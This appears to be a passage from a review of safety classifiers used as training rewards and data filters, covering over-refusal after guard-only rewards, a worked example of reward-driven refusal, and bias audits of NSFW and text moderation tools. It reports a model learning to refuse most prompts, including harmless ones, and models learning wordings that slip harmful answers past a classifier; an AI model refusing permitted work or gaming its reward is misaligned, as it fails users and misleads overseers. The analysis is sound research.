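| A safe refusal | 1 | −5 or h, whichever is lower |
| Any other safe answer | 1 | h |

The guard-only reward is 0 for both unsafe and "controversial" content, so it enforces the guard's strict line. The hybrid reward's formula includes only unsafe content, and the team doesn't say how it treats the controversial label.

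All the training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of requests and attempts to trick chatbots. The team had the model answer each prompt eight times. If the guard gave all eight answers the same verdict, the team dropped the prompt, because the model would learn nothing from it.

For the test, the team avoided Qwen3Guard and used WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model as judges. These are the results without thinking mode, in percent:

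| Model | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to the large Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
| Guard-only reward | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse almost everything. Most of these refusals were not mistakes, because 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful. But if the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, or 64 percent. Training did nothing to discourage this, because the model saw no harmless prompts and a refusal received as high a reward as the best possible answer. The model's scores in mathematics, programming and science barely moved, so the usual benchmarks would have been little help in detecting the problem.

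The hybrid model refused at most 117 prompts, so it must have given some other reply to at least 94 percent of the harmful ones, perhaps by offering safe information on the subject. WildGuard classified nearly all these replies as safe, while the larger Qwen model flagged more than an eighth of them. Judges seldom disagree about a flat refusal, but whether a careful partial answer counts as safe depends a good deal on the judge. Rewarding helpfulness led the model to answer again instead of refusing, which again raised the question of where the line should be.

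OpenAI had already used a more detailed reward of this kind in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split the desired behaviour into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The reward added these probabilities, each with its own weight, to an ordinary helpfulness score:

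total reward = helpfulness score + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + ...

The rules differed by type of request. For permitted requests near the policy's boundary, such as classifying a hateful text, the reward favoured complying, so a refusal lost points. Such rules give a developer much more say than a single verdict of safe or unsafe. Mu and colleagues could write them because they assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already deliberated and agreed on a content policy. They left how to reach that agreement outside the scope of their work. The method also needs a capable grading model. On a small hand-labelled set, the largest judged about 94 percent of the statements correctly and the smallest about 44 percent.

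### How a small gap in errors can become a large gap in behaviour

A classifier that makes somewhat more mistakes on one topic than another need not produce a model that is only somewhat more reluctant on that topic. An idealised example shows why. Suppose people ask a chatbot harmless questions about two topics, A and B. The classifier never flags a properly worded refusal, so refusing always earns 1. It wrongly flags 10 percent of the answers on topic A and 2 percent of those on topic B. A flagged answer earns 0 and any other answer earns 1, and on top of that, every answer earns a bonus of 0.05 for being helpful. The average rewards are:

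- refusing, on either topic: 1
- answering on topic A: 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95
- answering on topic B: 0.98 + 0.05 = 1.03

The model that earns the most reward always refuses on topic A and never refuses on topic B, even though the classifier's error rates on the two topics differ by only 8 percentage points. A person asking about topic A now gets no answer, whereas they would have got one nine times in ten if the classifier had only checked finished answers.

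Answering earns more reward than refusing when the bonus is larger than the share of answers that the classifier wrongly flags. With a bonus of 0.01, the best policy is to refuse on both topics, and with a bonus of 0.2 it is to answer on both. If the bonus lies between the two error rates, the best policy is to answer on the topic with the lower error rate and refuse on the other. Qwen's guard-only reward has no bonus, so refusing is the better policy whenever there is any risk of a false positive. The hybrid reward penalizes refusals. If a typical harmless answer has a helpfulness score of 0, the model does better to answer unless the guard flags more than half of its answers.

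Training rarely reaches such an extreme. Most teams add a KL penalty, which makes the model pay for drifting away from its original behaviour. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) If the model can only choose between refusing and answering, the best policy under this penalty follows a simple formula:

new odds of refusing = old odds × exp((reward for refusing − reward for answering) / β)

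Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model refuses 5 percent of harmless questions on both topics.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Refusals on topic A | Refusals on topic B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 0.3% |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

The gap in behaviour is only slightly wider than the gap in the classifier's errors when the penalty is strong, but nearly total when it is weak. Lee and colleagues, who trained chat models on the verdicts of the commercial judge Jev, used a β of 0.001 in their main experiments. Their models may not have behaved this way, because their reward differed from the one in this example and training usually stops long before it reaches the optimum. Still, their choice of β suggests that the penalty in common use may be too weak to prevent the problem.

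The example also assumes that false positives occur at random, so that the model can avoid them only by refusing. Real classifiers react to particular words and phrases. If the model can learn which ones, it can answer every question on topic A in wording that the classifier passes and earn 1.05, more than it would by refusing. People then get their answers, but in a narrower range of words and phrases. For instance, if the classifier tends to flag plain words for body parts, the model may learn to discuss sexual health in euphemisms, and this change wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

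Which of these a model learns probably depends on how easy each is to find. A refusal is short and similar for every question, so the model can discover it early, whereas the safe phrasings may differ between questions. The same process can teach a model harmful answers that the classifier misses. Lee and colleagues used the probability that Jev assigned to "safe" as the reward. Harmful answers that Jev passed with high confidence became rarer in all 11 runs, but in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harmful answers.

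### Keeping the model away from the boundary

Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training should take account of the filter that many companies also run on the finished model's answers. They think a model that has only learned to avoid the filter often produces answers just on the permitted side of the line, where the classifier is least reliable. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure whether ordinary training moves answers towards the line.

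The argument compares the value of an answer on either side of the threshold. Let t be the probability that an answer is unsafe, u its value to the user, and λ the harm of withholding a safe answer.

- If the filter shows the answer, its expected value is u − t.
- If the filter withholds it, the expected value is −λ(1 − t).

If all answers are equally useful, the value of a shown answer falls as t rises towards the threshold, because the risk of harm grows. Above the threshold, where the filter withholds answers, the value rises again with t, because the withheld answer is less likely to be harmless. The worst answers for the whole system are therefore those near the threshold. Ordinary safety training reduces t at every point, so it doesn't account for the rise in value above the threshold.

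Ball and Haupt therefore reward answers that the classifier is certain are either safe or unsafe. In the version that uses the classifier alone, an answer loses nothing if t is 0 or 1 and loses the most, half a point, if t is 0.5. The main version adds a score for helpfulness. Apart from that score, its formula as printed also gives an answer rated certainly unsafe one point more than an answer rated certainly safe. The helpfulness score presumably outweighed this difference, because the models did become safer.

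The researchers trained four models of different sizes, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the classifier, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the results after filtering. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell for all four models, including from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose significantly for two models and didn't change significantly for the others. When the team left out the helpfulness score, the three larger models did about as well, but the smallest refused nearly everything, and its helpfulness fell from 2.13 to 1.40. Another variant encouraged openly unsafe answers to unsafe prompts so that the filter could catch them more easily, but this backfired because the filter still missed some of them.

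This method lets the classifier influence a wider range of content. Reasonable people often disagree about borderline answers, and a model that stays clear of the line gives fewer of them, including those the filter would have passed. The method also doesn't correct the classifier's confident mistakes. If a classifier is certain that a harmless joke in some dialect is abusive, the joke lies far from the boundary, and nothing in the training marks the verdict as an error. Because the model learns to rely on the filter, anyone who later removes the filter gets a model whose training didn't consistently discourage openly unsafe answers.

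### Rewarding and counting nudity

An image generator can learn from a reward without a dedicated safety classifier, but someone still has to define what is unsafe. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 using a model that places texts and images in a shared space, with pictures close to the words that describe them. They calculated the direction in this space from a set of unsafe phrases to a set of safe ones. When a prompt lay on the unsafe side, they shifted its position in the safe direction and rewarded pictures for resembling the shifted prompt. The people who chose the phrases therefore decided what counted as unsafe, instead of the people who label a classifier's training data.

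After retraining the model, the team used a classifier, NudeNet, to measure the result. They generated pictures from 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and counted the body parts that NudeNet detected at a threshold of 0.6. It detected 646 in the original model's pictures and 15 in those from the best version of the retrained model. Like the count that Vysotskyi's team used, this one includes feet, bellies and armpits, which the table separates from the other body parts.

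| Model | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | Feet, bellies and armpits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 304 | 342 | 646 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The reduction in nudity is real and very large on either count. But nearly all the difference between the version with 15 detections and the main version comes from fewer detections of feet, bellies and armpits. The version with 15 detections also does much worse on a broader measure. The detector Q16 flagged 33.4 percent of its pictures as inappropriate, compared with 18.1 percent for the main version and 48.9 percent for the original model. The paper's abstract reports the 15 detections and the 18.1 percent together, though they come from different versions.

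A team that picks the model with the lowest NudeNet total also picks the one that shows the fewest bellies and armpits, and so perhaps the fewest swimmers and dancers. A detector can therefore influence a model without supplying the reward, because researchers prefer the model that scores best. All the prompts in this test come from a collection meant to provoke inappropriate images, so the count doesn't show how the model handles a request for a beach scene.

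### Does a scorer's bias reach the outputs?

The worked example shows how a classifier's uneven errors could make a model treat groups differently. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for images. It examined other scorers, which rate a picture's quality or how well it fits a prompt. Developers use these to train image generators, much as they use safety classifiers.

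An image generator of this type starts from random noise and turns it into a picture. The researchers left the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged and altered only the starting noise, step by step, to raise the picture's score. This shows how optimizing for a scorer changes a picture, but it doesn't test whether a model trained on the scorer would show the bias in its later pictures.

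Raising the score from PickScore, which imitates people's preferences between pictures, increased the share of NSFW pictures by an average of 19 percentage points when the subject was female and 7 points when the subject was male. The team measured this with a separate NSFW classifier, which could have exaggerated the gap if it flags women more readily. But the proportion of the visible person that is bare skin, which doesn't depend on the classifier, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

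In another test, the researchers started with pictures of people of different races and used prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the pictures' scores from one of two preference models, HPS or ImageReward, neither of which was meant to judge race. Among the people who weren't White at the start, the researchers' measure of perceived race classed 89 percent as White with HPS and 76 percent with ImageReward.

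Safety classifiers would often push a generator in the opposite direction from PickScore. A detector that mistakes ordinary pictures of women for nudity would reward the generator for covering women up or leaving them out. The study doesn't test this, but its results make it plausible, because they show that a score can carry preferences its makers never stated and that optimising for the score can make those preferences show up in the pictures.

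There is direct evidence that chat models refuse toxic requests about some groups more often than others, but not of why. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 toxic requests with a blank for the target, filled in the names of 41 groups, and sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All three refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or Muslim than when it was American, Canadian, French or Taoist. Gemini and Llama also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

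These requests were harmful, so the groups with the most refusals were the best protected. This is the reverse of the problem in the worked example, where people with harmless questions lose out, but it still shows that a model's refusals can depend on who a request is about when nothing else changes. Switching Gemini's adjustable safety filter on or off made little difference, which suggests that the pattern comes from the model or from a safeguard that users can't adjust. Khorramrouz and Levy didn't investigate the cause, and the developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to find out.

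Older research traced a disparity from a classifier into a trained language model. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, removed documents from C4 if Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored them above a threshold, and trained new models on the remainder. The models' output was less toxic by automatic measures, but they were worse at predicting text about marginalised groups or in those groups' dialects. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar loss for African American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They attribute it to misleading patterns in the toxicity data, in which harmless mentions of a group are too often labelled toxic. Both studies measured how well a model predicts text, and neither used a guard model's verdicts as a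 reward for a chatbot, so they don't show how large the effect would be on refusals.

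## Audits of image classifiers: gender, skin tone and age

Testing a classifier for bias is simpler than tracing a bias through training. An auditor runs the classifier on pictures that are all supposed to be harmless, counts every flag as a false positive, and compares the false positive rates for different groups of people. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) did this in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* with three detectors that other researchers and companies had already used on training data or generated pictures.

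### How the three detectors work

The first classifier, which the auditors call NSFW-CNN, is a conventional image-recognition network. It scores each picture from 0 to 1 in five categories (porn, hentai, sexy, drawings and neutral), and a picture counts as NSFW if its porn score is above 0.7. Its builders trained it on pictures scraped from the web but don't specify how many.

The other two start from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The embedding of a picture lies close to the embedding of words that describe it. The CLIP-classifier passes the picture's embedding to a small network, trained on about 242,000 images, which returns a single score, again with a cut-off of 0.7. LAION released this detector alongside its LAION-5B dataset, so it is probably the one Stability AI used to filter the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

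CLIP-distance is the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaces a flagged picture with a black one. It has no training set of its own. Its makers chose 17 NSFW concepts and stored an embedding for each. The checker compares every new picture with all 17, using a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (picture · concept) / (length of picture × length of concept)

Here "picture" and "concept" are the two embeddings, and their similarity is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. If the similarity to any concept exceeds a threshold, the checker blacks out the picture. The makers did not publish the words behind the 17 embeddings, so a user whose picture is blacked out can't look up which concept it matched.

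Leu and colleagues ran the detectors on photographs of people from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a large collection of captioned web images, and MSCOCO, which consists mostly of everyday scenes. Paid annotators had already recorded the gender and skin tone they perceived, and for GCC also the age. The auditors kept only pictures in which everybody belonged to the same group. As a control, they used 11,685 pictures without people.

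| Detector | Flagged, no people | Flagged, GCC | Flagged, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.01% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

(The paper prints 0.397 percent for NSFW-CNN on the control set, but its count of 10 images works out to 0.09.)

The CLIP-classifier flagged one picture without people and 834 of the 11,106 GCC pictures, so nearly all its mistakes involve people. CLIP-distance made about as many mistakes on the control set as on MSCOCO. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something among the 17 concepts.

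### Women and men

| Detector | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On GCC, the CLIP-classifier flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity.

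To find out which parts of a picture affected the CLIP-classifier's score, the auditors covered random parts and measured the change. The most influential part was nearly always a face, usually a woman's. In one picture it was the face of a woman standing beside a man who wore much less than she did.

A classifier can pick up such a cue without anyone intending it, because it learns from the differences between its unsafe and safe training pictures. Suppose, with invented proportions, that women appear in 90 percent of the unsafe pictures and 40 percent of the safe ones, and men in the rest. A woman in the picture then multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by 90/40, or 2.25, and a man multiplies them by 10/60, or about 0.17. The odds for a picture of a woman would be 13.5 times those for an otherwise identical picture of a man. The builders of the two trained detectors published too little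 about their data to work out the real proportions. CLIP-distance has no such training set, which may be why it treats women and men more alike.

The 18.5 percent figure needs some caution, because the auditors assumed that every GCC picture was safe. Google had removed pornography from the collection, but a picture can be suggestive without being pornographic. The women in GCC also appear in different kinds of picture from the men. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the GCC annotations, reports that 43 percent of the women were posing, compared with 21 percent of the men, and 5 percent were doing sport, compared with 27 percent of the men. Some of the gap may therefore come from the pictures rather than the classifier. The MSCOCO result is probably better evidence, and the CLIP-classifier still flagged women in that dataset more than six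 times as often as men.

Some detectors treat women differently because somebody wrote the rule that way. The NudeNet categories that *Haste Makes Waste?* counts as unsafe include an exposed female breast but no male chest. People can read that rule and object to it, but they have no written rule to challenge if a classifier rates a picture as less safe because it shows a woman's face.

Commercial tools show a similar pattern. According to the Pulitzer Center, two Guardian journalists ran hundreds of photographs, including some of people exercising or having medical tests, through detectors from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The tools rated women as more "racy" than men in comparable pictures. Text filters seem to show the same pattern. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that every rule-based or classifier-based harm filter it tested removed mentions of women at a higher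 rate than mentions of men.

### Age

The paper's discussion of age contradicts its own table. According to the text, NSFW-CNN and the CLIP-classifier flag children most often. In the table it is NSFW-CNN and CLIP-distance, while the CLIP-classifier flags young adults about ten times as often as children. These are the table's figures, which cover GCC only:

| Detector | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
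|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The oldest group had 223 pictures, so 5.8 percent is 13 pictures. The audit also doesn't break down the age results by gender, so the peak for young adults could partly be a peak for young women. An older analysis of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition, suggests this. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Birhane and Prabhu found that the image classes with the highest NSFW scores were those that mostly showed young women. However, the bikini class scored highest, and their score counted "sexy" pictures as NSFW, so these high scores weren't necessarily mistakes.

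Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues find this especially concerning, but there is also a case for removing such pictures. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after an investigator identified thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in it. A dataset builder might reasonably choose to lose every picture of an undressed child, family snapshots included, rather than keep one image of abuse. That would be a defensible policy if somebody had chosen it, but a general-purpose porn score doesn't apply it consistently: CLIP-distance flagged 68 of the 745 pictures of children, while the other two classifiers flagged eight or nine.

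### What such a filter does to a dataset

If a developer filtered the GCC pictures with the CLIP-classifier, about 3,289 of the 4,037 pictures of women would remain, and about 7,022 of the 7,069 pictures of men. The women's share would fall from 36.3 to 31.9 percent.

The change depends on the share of each group's pictures that survives:

new ratio of women to men = old ratio × (share of women's pictures kept / share of men's pictures kept)

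In this case that is 0.571 × (0.815 / 0.993), or about 0.47. A large relative gap in false positives therefore has little effect on the gender balance if both rates are low. NSFW-CNN flags women about six times as often as men on GCC, but filtering with it would lower the women's share only to 36.1 percent. CLIP-distance would lower it to 36.0 percent, and the CLIP-classifier would lower the women's share of MSCOCO from 31.1 to 30.1 percent.

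These figures probably understate what happens when developers filter more strictly. Leu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, whereas Stability AI started with 0.1. Strict thresholds were still in use in 2026, when *Haste Makes Waste?* kept only pictures with a LAION score below 0.2 from LAION-Pop, a selection from LAION-5B, and described this as a conservative choice that retains over 90 percent of the data. That could still mean losing almost a tenth of the pictures, and the overall percentage does not show who was in them. Combining detectors, as Aubin and colleagues did for MONET, can also increase the loss, because the combination removes at least as many pictures of women as whichever single detector removes the most.

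A headcount also misses changes in what the remaining pictures show. If the filter mostly removes close-ups of young women, the women left in the dataset will be older or further from the camera, and a generator trained on the dataset will learn from those pictures.

### Pictures from a generator

Several studies run NSFW detectors on generated pictures instead of photographs. This is closer to how developers use the detectors as a reward or a measure, but it can mix bias in the detector with bias in the generator. If a detector flags women more often, it may be misclassifying them more often, or the generator may be producing pictures of them with fewer clothes.

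Garcia and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 4,614 GCC pictures as prompts, and its safety checker flagged 36 of the results. Women appeared in 35.0 percent of the original pictures but accounted for 51.6 percent of the flags. The researchers say they can't tell which of the two biases was responsible. The audit of photographs doesn't settle the question either. About 43 percent of the GCC photographs that CLIP-distance wrongly flagged showed women, and with so few flags, the difference between 43 and 52 percent is about three pictures.

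In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that the same filter could block a larger share of pictures of women or of men, depending on the prompts. The Google team generated 40,904 pictures and imagined a filter that blocks the 5 percent with the highest scores for sexual content. When the prompt didn't mention gender, the filter would have blocked 4.8 percent of the pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1 percent of those of masculine-looking people. When prompts differed only in whether they asked for a woman or a man (a female or a male doctor in an office, for instance), it would have blocked 1.2 percent of the pictures for women and 2.4 percent for men.

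The prompts could explain the reversal. Over half of the full set was adversarial, and the sexual prompts produced more women than men, so women may have appeared more often in the pictures that deserved a high score. Matched prompts remove that difference, though the two doctors may still wear different clothes in the generated pictures. Hao and colleagues conclude that the filter could be considered fair in the matched test, because the rates lie within about a percentage point of each other. By that standard, a filter that blocks few pictures overall could pass even if it blocked one group twice as often as another. The cut-off score was also very low, about 0.09 out of 1. A filter set to block the highest-scoring 5 percent of pictures will block that share even if all the pictures are tame.

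For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 portraits with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman". They made 200 portraits for each combination of model, race, gender and description. An NSFW detector flagged the women more often than the men. The researchers also looked at the pictures and found that both models showed women with more bare skin around the neck, shoulders and chest. They point out that the detector may be biased, so they can't tell from the flags how much the generator contributed to the gap. They also chart the rates by race, but their written conclusions about NSFW flags concern only gender.

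Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data that a classifier had already filtered, so the way it draws women may partly result from that classifier's mistakes. A measure that doesn't depend on an NSFW detector, such as the proportion of bare skin that Abdel Magid and colleagues used, helps separate the image generator's bias from the detector's.

### The DataComp filter

A picture that passes the NSFW filter often has to pass a quality filter too. In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues audited this step for DataComp, a benchmark built on a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The filter uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its caption and keeps the best-matching 30 percent. It isn't a safety classifier, but developers run it after one, so it removes more pictures from those the classifier let through.

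The team applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender of people in a sample of about 11,000 pictures. Pictures of men outnumbered those of women by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent afterwards, so the women's share fell from about 41 to 38 percent, nearly as large a drop as in the GCC calculation. A second way of guessing gender gave a smaller gap, with 28 percent of the men's pictures and 25 percent of the women's passing the filter. The filter also removed older women and younger men at higher rates.

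Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" failed the CLIP filter much more often than captions with other words for identity. The C4 word list had a similar effect on web pages, but it removed pages for containing listed words, and CLIP has no such list. One possible reason for the CLIP result is that a photograph of two people rarely shows their sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it matches the picture less well. Hong and colleagues caution that they found only correlations. For example, pictures of one group may come from websites that write better captions.

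They also found that DataComp's NSFW filter had missed many sexually explicit captions. There were 211 in a sample of about 400,000 pairs that had passed the filter, which suggests between 6.3 and 7.2 million in the whole pool.

### Skin tone

All three NSFW detectors in the audit by Leu and colleagues flagged lighter skin more often, although other vision systems make more mistakes about people with darker skin. For example, when Doh and colleagues tested a face-analysis program called InsightFace on plain portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it recognised 92.5 percent of the White women as women but only 58.5 percent of the Black women.

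| Detector | GCC, lighter | GCC, darker | MSCOCO, lighter | MSCOCO, darker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 8.4% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The auditors advise caution because they had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. On GCC, they had 1,048 pictures of darker-skinned people, of which the three detectors flagged about 1, 20 and 17. Rates based on so few flagged pictures are imprecise, but the CLIP-classifier's true rate for darker skin is probably between 1 and 3 percent. That is far below the 8.4 percent for lighter skin, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

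More seriously, the audit doesn't report results by skin tone and gender together. In the GCC annotations, women were 823 of the 3,664 people perceived as Black, or 22 percent, compared with 35 percent of everyone. If skin tone made no difference, the CLIP-classifier's false positive rates for women and men would still average about 4.6 percent in a group that is 22 percent women and 6.9 percent in one that is 35 percent women. The gender mix could account for roughly a third of the skin-tone gap on GCC. This estimate is rough because "Black" and "darker skin" were separate annotations.

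Other studies give a less uniform picture:

| Study | What it tested | Result by skin tone or race |
|---|---|---|
| Leu and colleagues | Three NSFW detectors on photographs | More false positives for lighter skin |
| Garcia and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's checker on generated pictures | No prominent difference, from 36 flags |
| Hong and colleagues | A caption-matching filter on web images | Asian people's pictures removed most, then White, Latino and Black people's |

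None of the three audits found that images of people with darker skin were removed more often. But the filter in the last row doesn't look for nudity, and its racial groups come from CLIP's own associations.

The arithmetic that explains the gender gap also applies to skin tone, and it can work against either light or dark skin. A detector can learn to treat a skin tone as a warning sign when it is more common in the unsafe training pictures than in the safe ones. This happens to light skin if the pornography in the training set shows mostly light-skinned people and the safe pictures are more varied. It happens to dark skin if, for example, a third of the people in the unsafe pictures have darker skin and the safe pictures come from a collection like GCC, where only about one in six of the people annotated does. Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that a fifth of the captions for "Latina"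 in Stable Diffusion's training data contained explicit terms, and a detector trained on similar data could well learn to flag Latina women.

Older detectors depended more directly on skin colour. *A Novel Nudity Detection Algorithm for Web and Mobile Application Development* (2020) describes a program that starts by identifying skin-coloured pixels. If the range of colours it counts as skin is too narrow to include dark skin, such a program will flag fewer pictures of dark-skinned people, clothed or not. NudeNet detects particular body parts instead, so skin colour needn't matter as much, though it could still affect how well the program recognises those parts.

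Evidence on newer tools is thin. *Exploring the Robustness of AI-Driven Tools in Digital Forensics* (2024), a preliminary study, found that NudeNet identified every nude picture in its test. A commercial forensic tool recognised nudity on different skin tones but missed some pictures for no obvious reason. The study doesn't give error rates by skin tone. Rastogi and colleagues tested the guard models LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, but they compared groups of raters, so their results don't show whether the guards' decisions vary with who is pictured.

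A detector may have a low false positive rate for a group because it flags fewer pictures of that group overall, including explicit ones. Leu and colleagues did not measure missed nudity, partly because they lacked reliable test sets and partly because downloading such material raises ethical problems. If the CLIP-classifier misses more nudity on darker skin, a developer who uses it to filter training data will keep relatively more explicit pictures of dark-skinned people, and the generator may learn to sexualise them.

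## Audits of text classifiers: dialect, LGBTQ speech and reclaimed slurs

A text classifier can learn to treat a harmless word as a sign of abuse. People who attack gay people often use the word "gay", so it appears in many of the texts that labellers mark as abusive. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) looked at sentences in HateXplain, a collection of short posts, that contained neutral words for marginalised groups. Labellers had marked 85 percent of them as hate speech. A classifier trained on those sentences would estimate an 85 percent chance of hate in a new sentence if its only evidence were the presence of such a word. The rest of the sentence can lower that estimate, but a sentence as short as "I'm gay" contains little other evidence.

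Raters also make errors. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who don't speak African American English often perceive it as obscene or offensive. If such raters mark harmless posts as offensive, a classifier trained on their labels learns to treat the dialect's grammar and spelling as signs of abuse. Testing the classifier against labels from the same raters won't reveal the problem, because the test counts their mistakes as correct answers.

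Researchers described these problems before guard models existed. Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers often flagged statements such as "I'm gay". Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that both labels and classifiers were biased against African American English, so tweets in the dialect were more likely to be marked offensive. Dias Oliva and colleagues studied drag queens' posts and found that Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective API, systematically over-flagged LGBTQ speech.

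### Five commercial services

Hartmann's team wanted to know whether companies had fixed these well-known faults in the moderation services they sell or give away. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The texts came from four labelled collections. Civil Comments has longer online comments, HateXplain has short posts with explicit language, and SBIC and ToxiGen contain a lot of hate that avoids slurs. Much of ToxiGen is machine-written.

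In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless texts the service flagged, and the second is the percentage of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 5.6 / about 54 |
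| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

(The paper prints 33.2 percent for the hateful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service missed, but the accuracy it reports implies about 54.)

Every service flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where slurs and insults are common. On ToxiGen, most services flagged few harmless sentences but missed more than half of the hateful ones. Perspective, the most lenient, missed three quarters.

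To compare groups, the team used a version of AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance is 50 percent, and no threshold is involved. For each group, half of the test texts concerned that group and half came from the whole collection. These are the results for Civil Comments, in percent:

| Service | Women | Muslims | Black people | LGBTQ people |
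|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95 | 89 | 86 | 85 |
| Google | 61 | 57 | 66 | 60 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 63 | 58 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 79 | 74 | 73 | 72 |
| Perspective | 94 | 89 | 87 | 86 |

The ranking of groups by classifier performance isn't stable. On HateXplain, the Amazon and OpenAI services did better on texts about LGBTQ people than on those about any other group. The most extreme result was on ToxiGen, where Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Since 200 of those sentences were harmless, it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

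Differences like these may come partly from the texts, since one group's harmless sentences can be harder to judge than another's. The team therefore took sentences that mention a marginalised group and swapped in the word for the corresponding dominant group, producing nearly 35,000 pairs to compare. On average, every service gave higher hate scores to words for LGBTQ people than to their counterparts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" added 0.24 to the score and "LGBTQ+" added 0.05. If the threshold were 0.5, a harmless sentence that scores 0.3 when it mentions straight people would exceed the threshold when it mentions gay people. Words for Latinx people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

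The researchers also examined which words led to mistakes, by masking parts of a sentence and measuring how the score changed. Words such as "gay", "Jews" and "Muslim" contributed heavily to false positives. Of the 50 groups of words that contributed most to Google's service flagging harmless ToxiGen sentences, 26 were names for identities. In the hateful sentences that services missed, positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the score.

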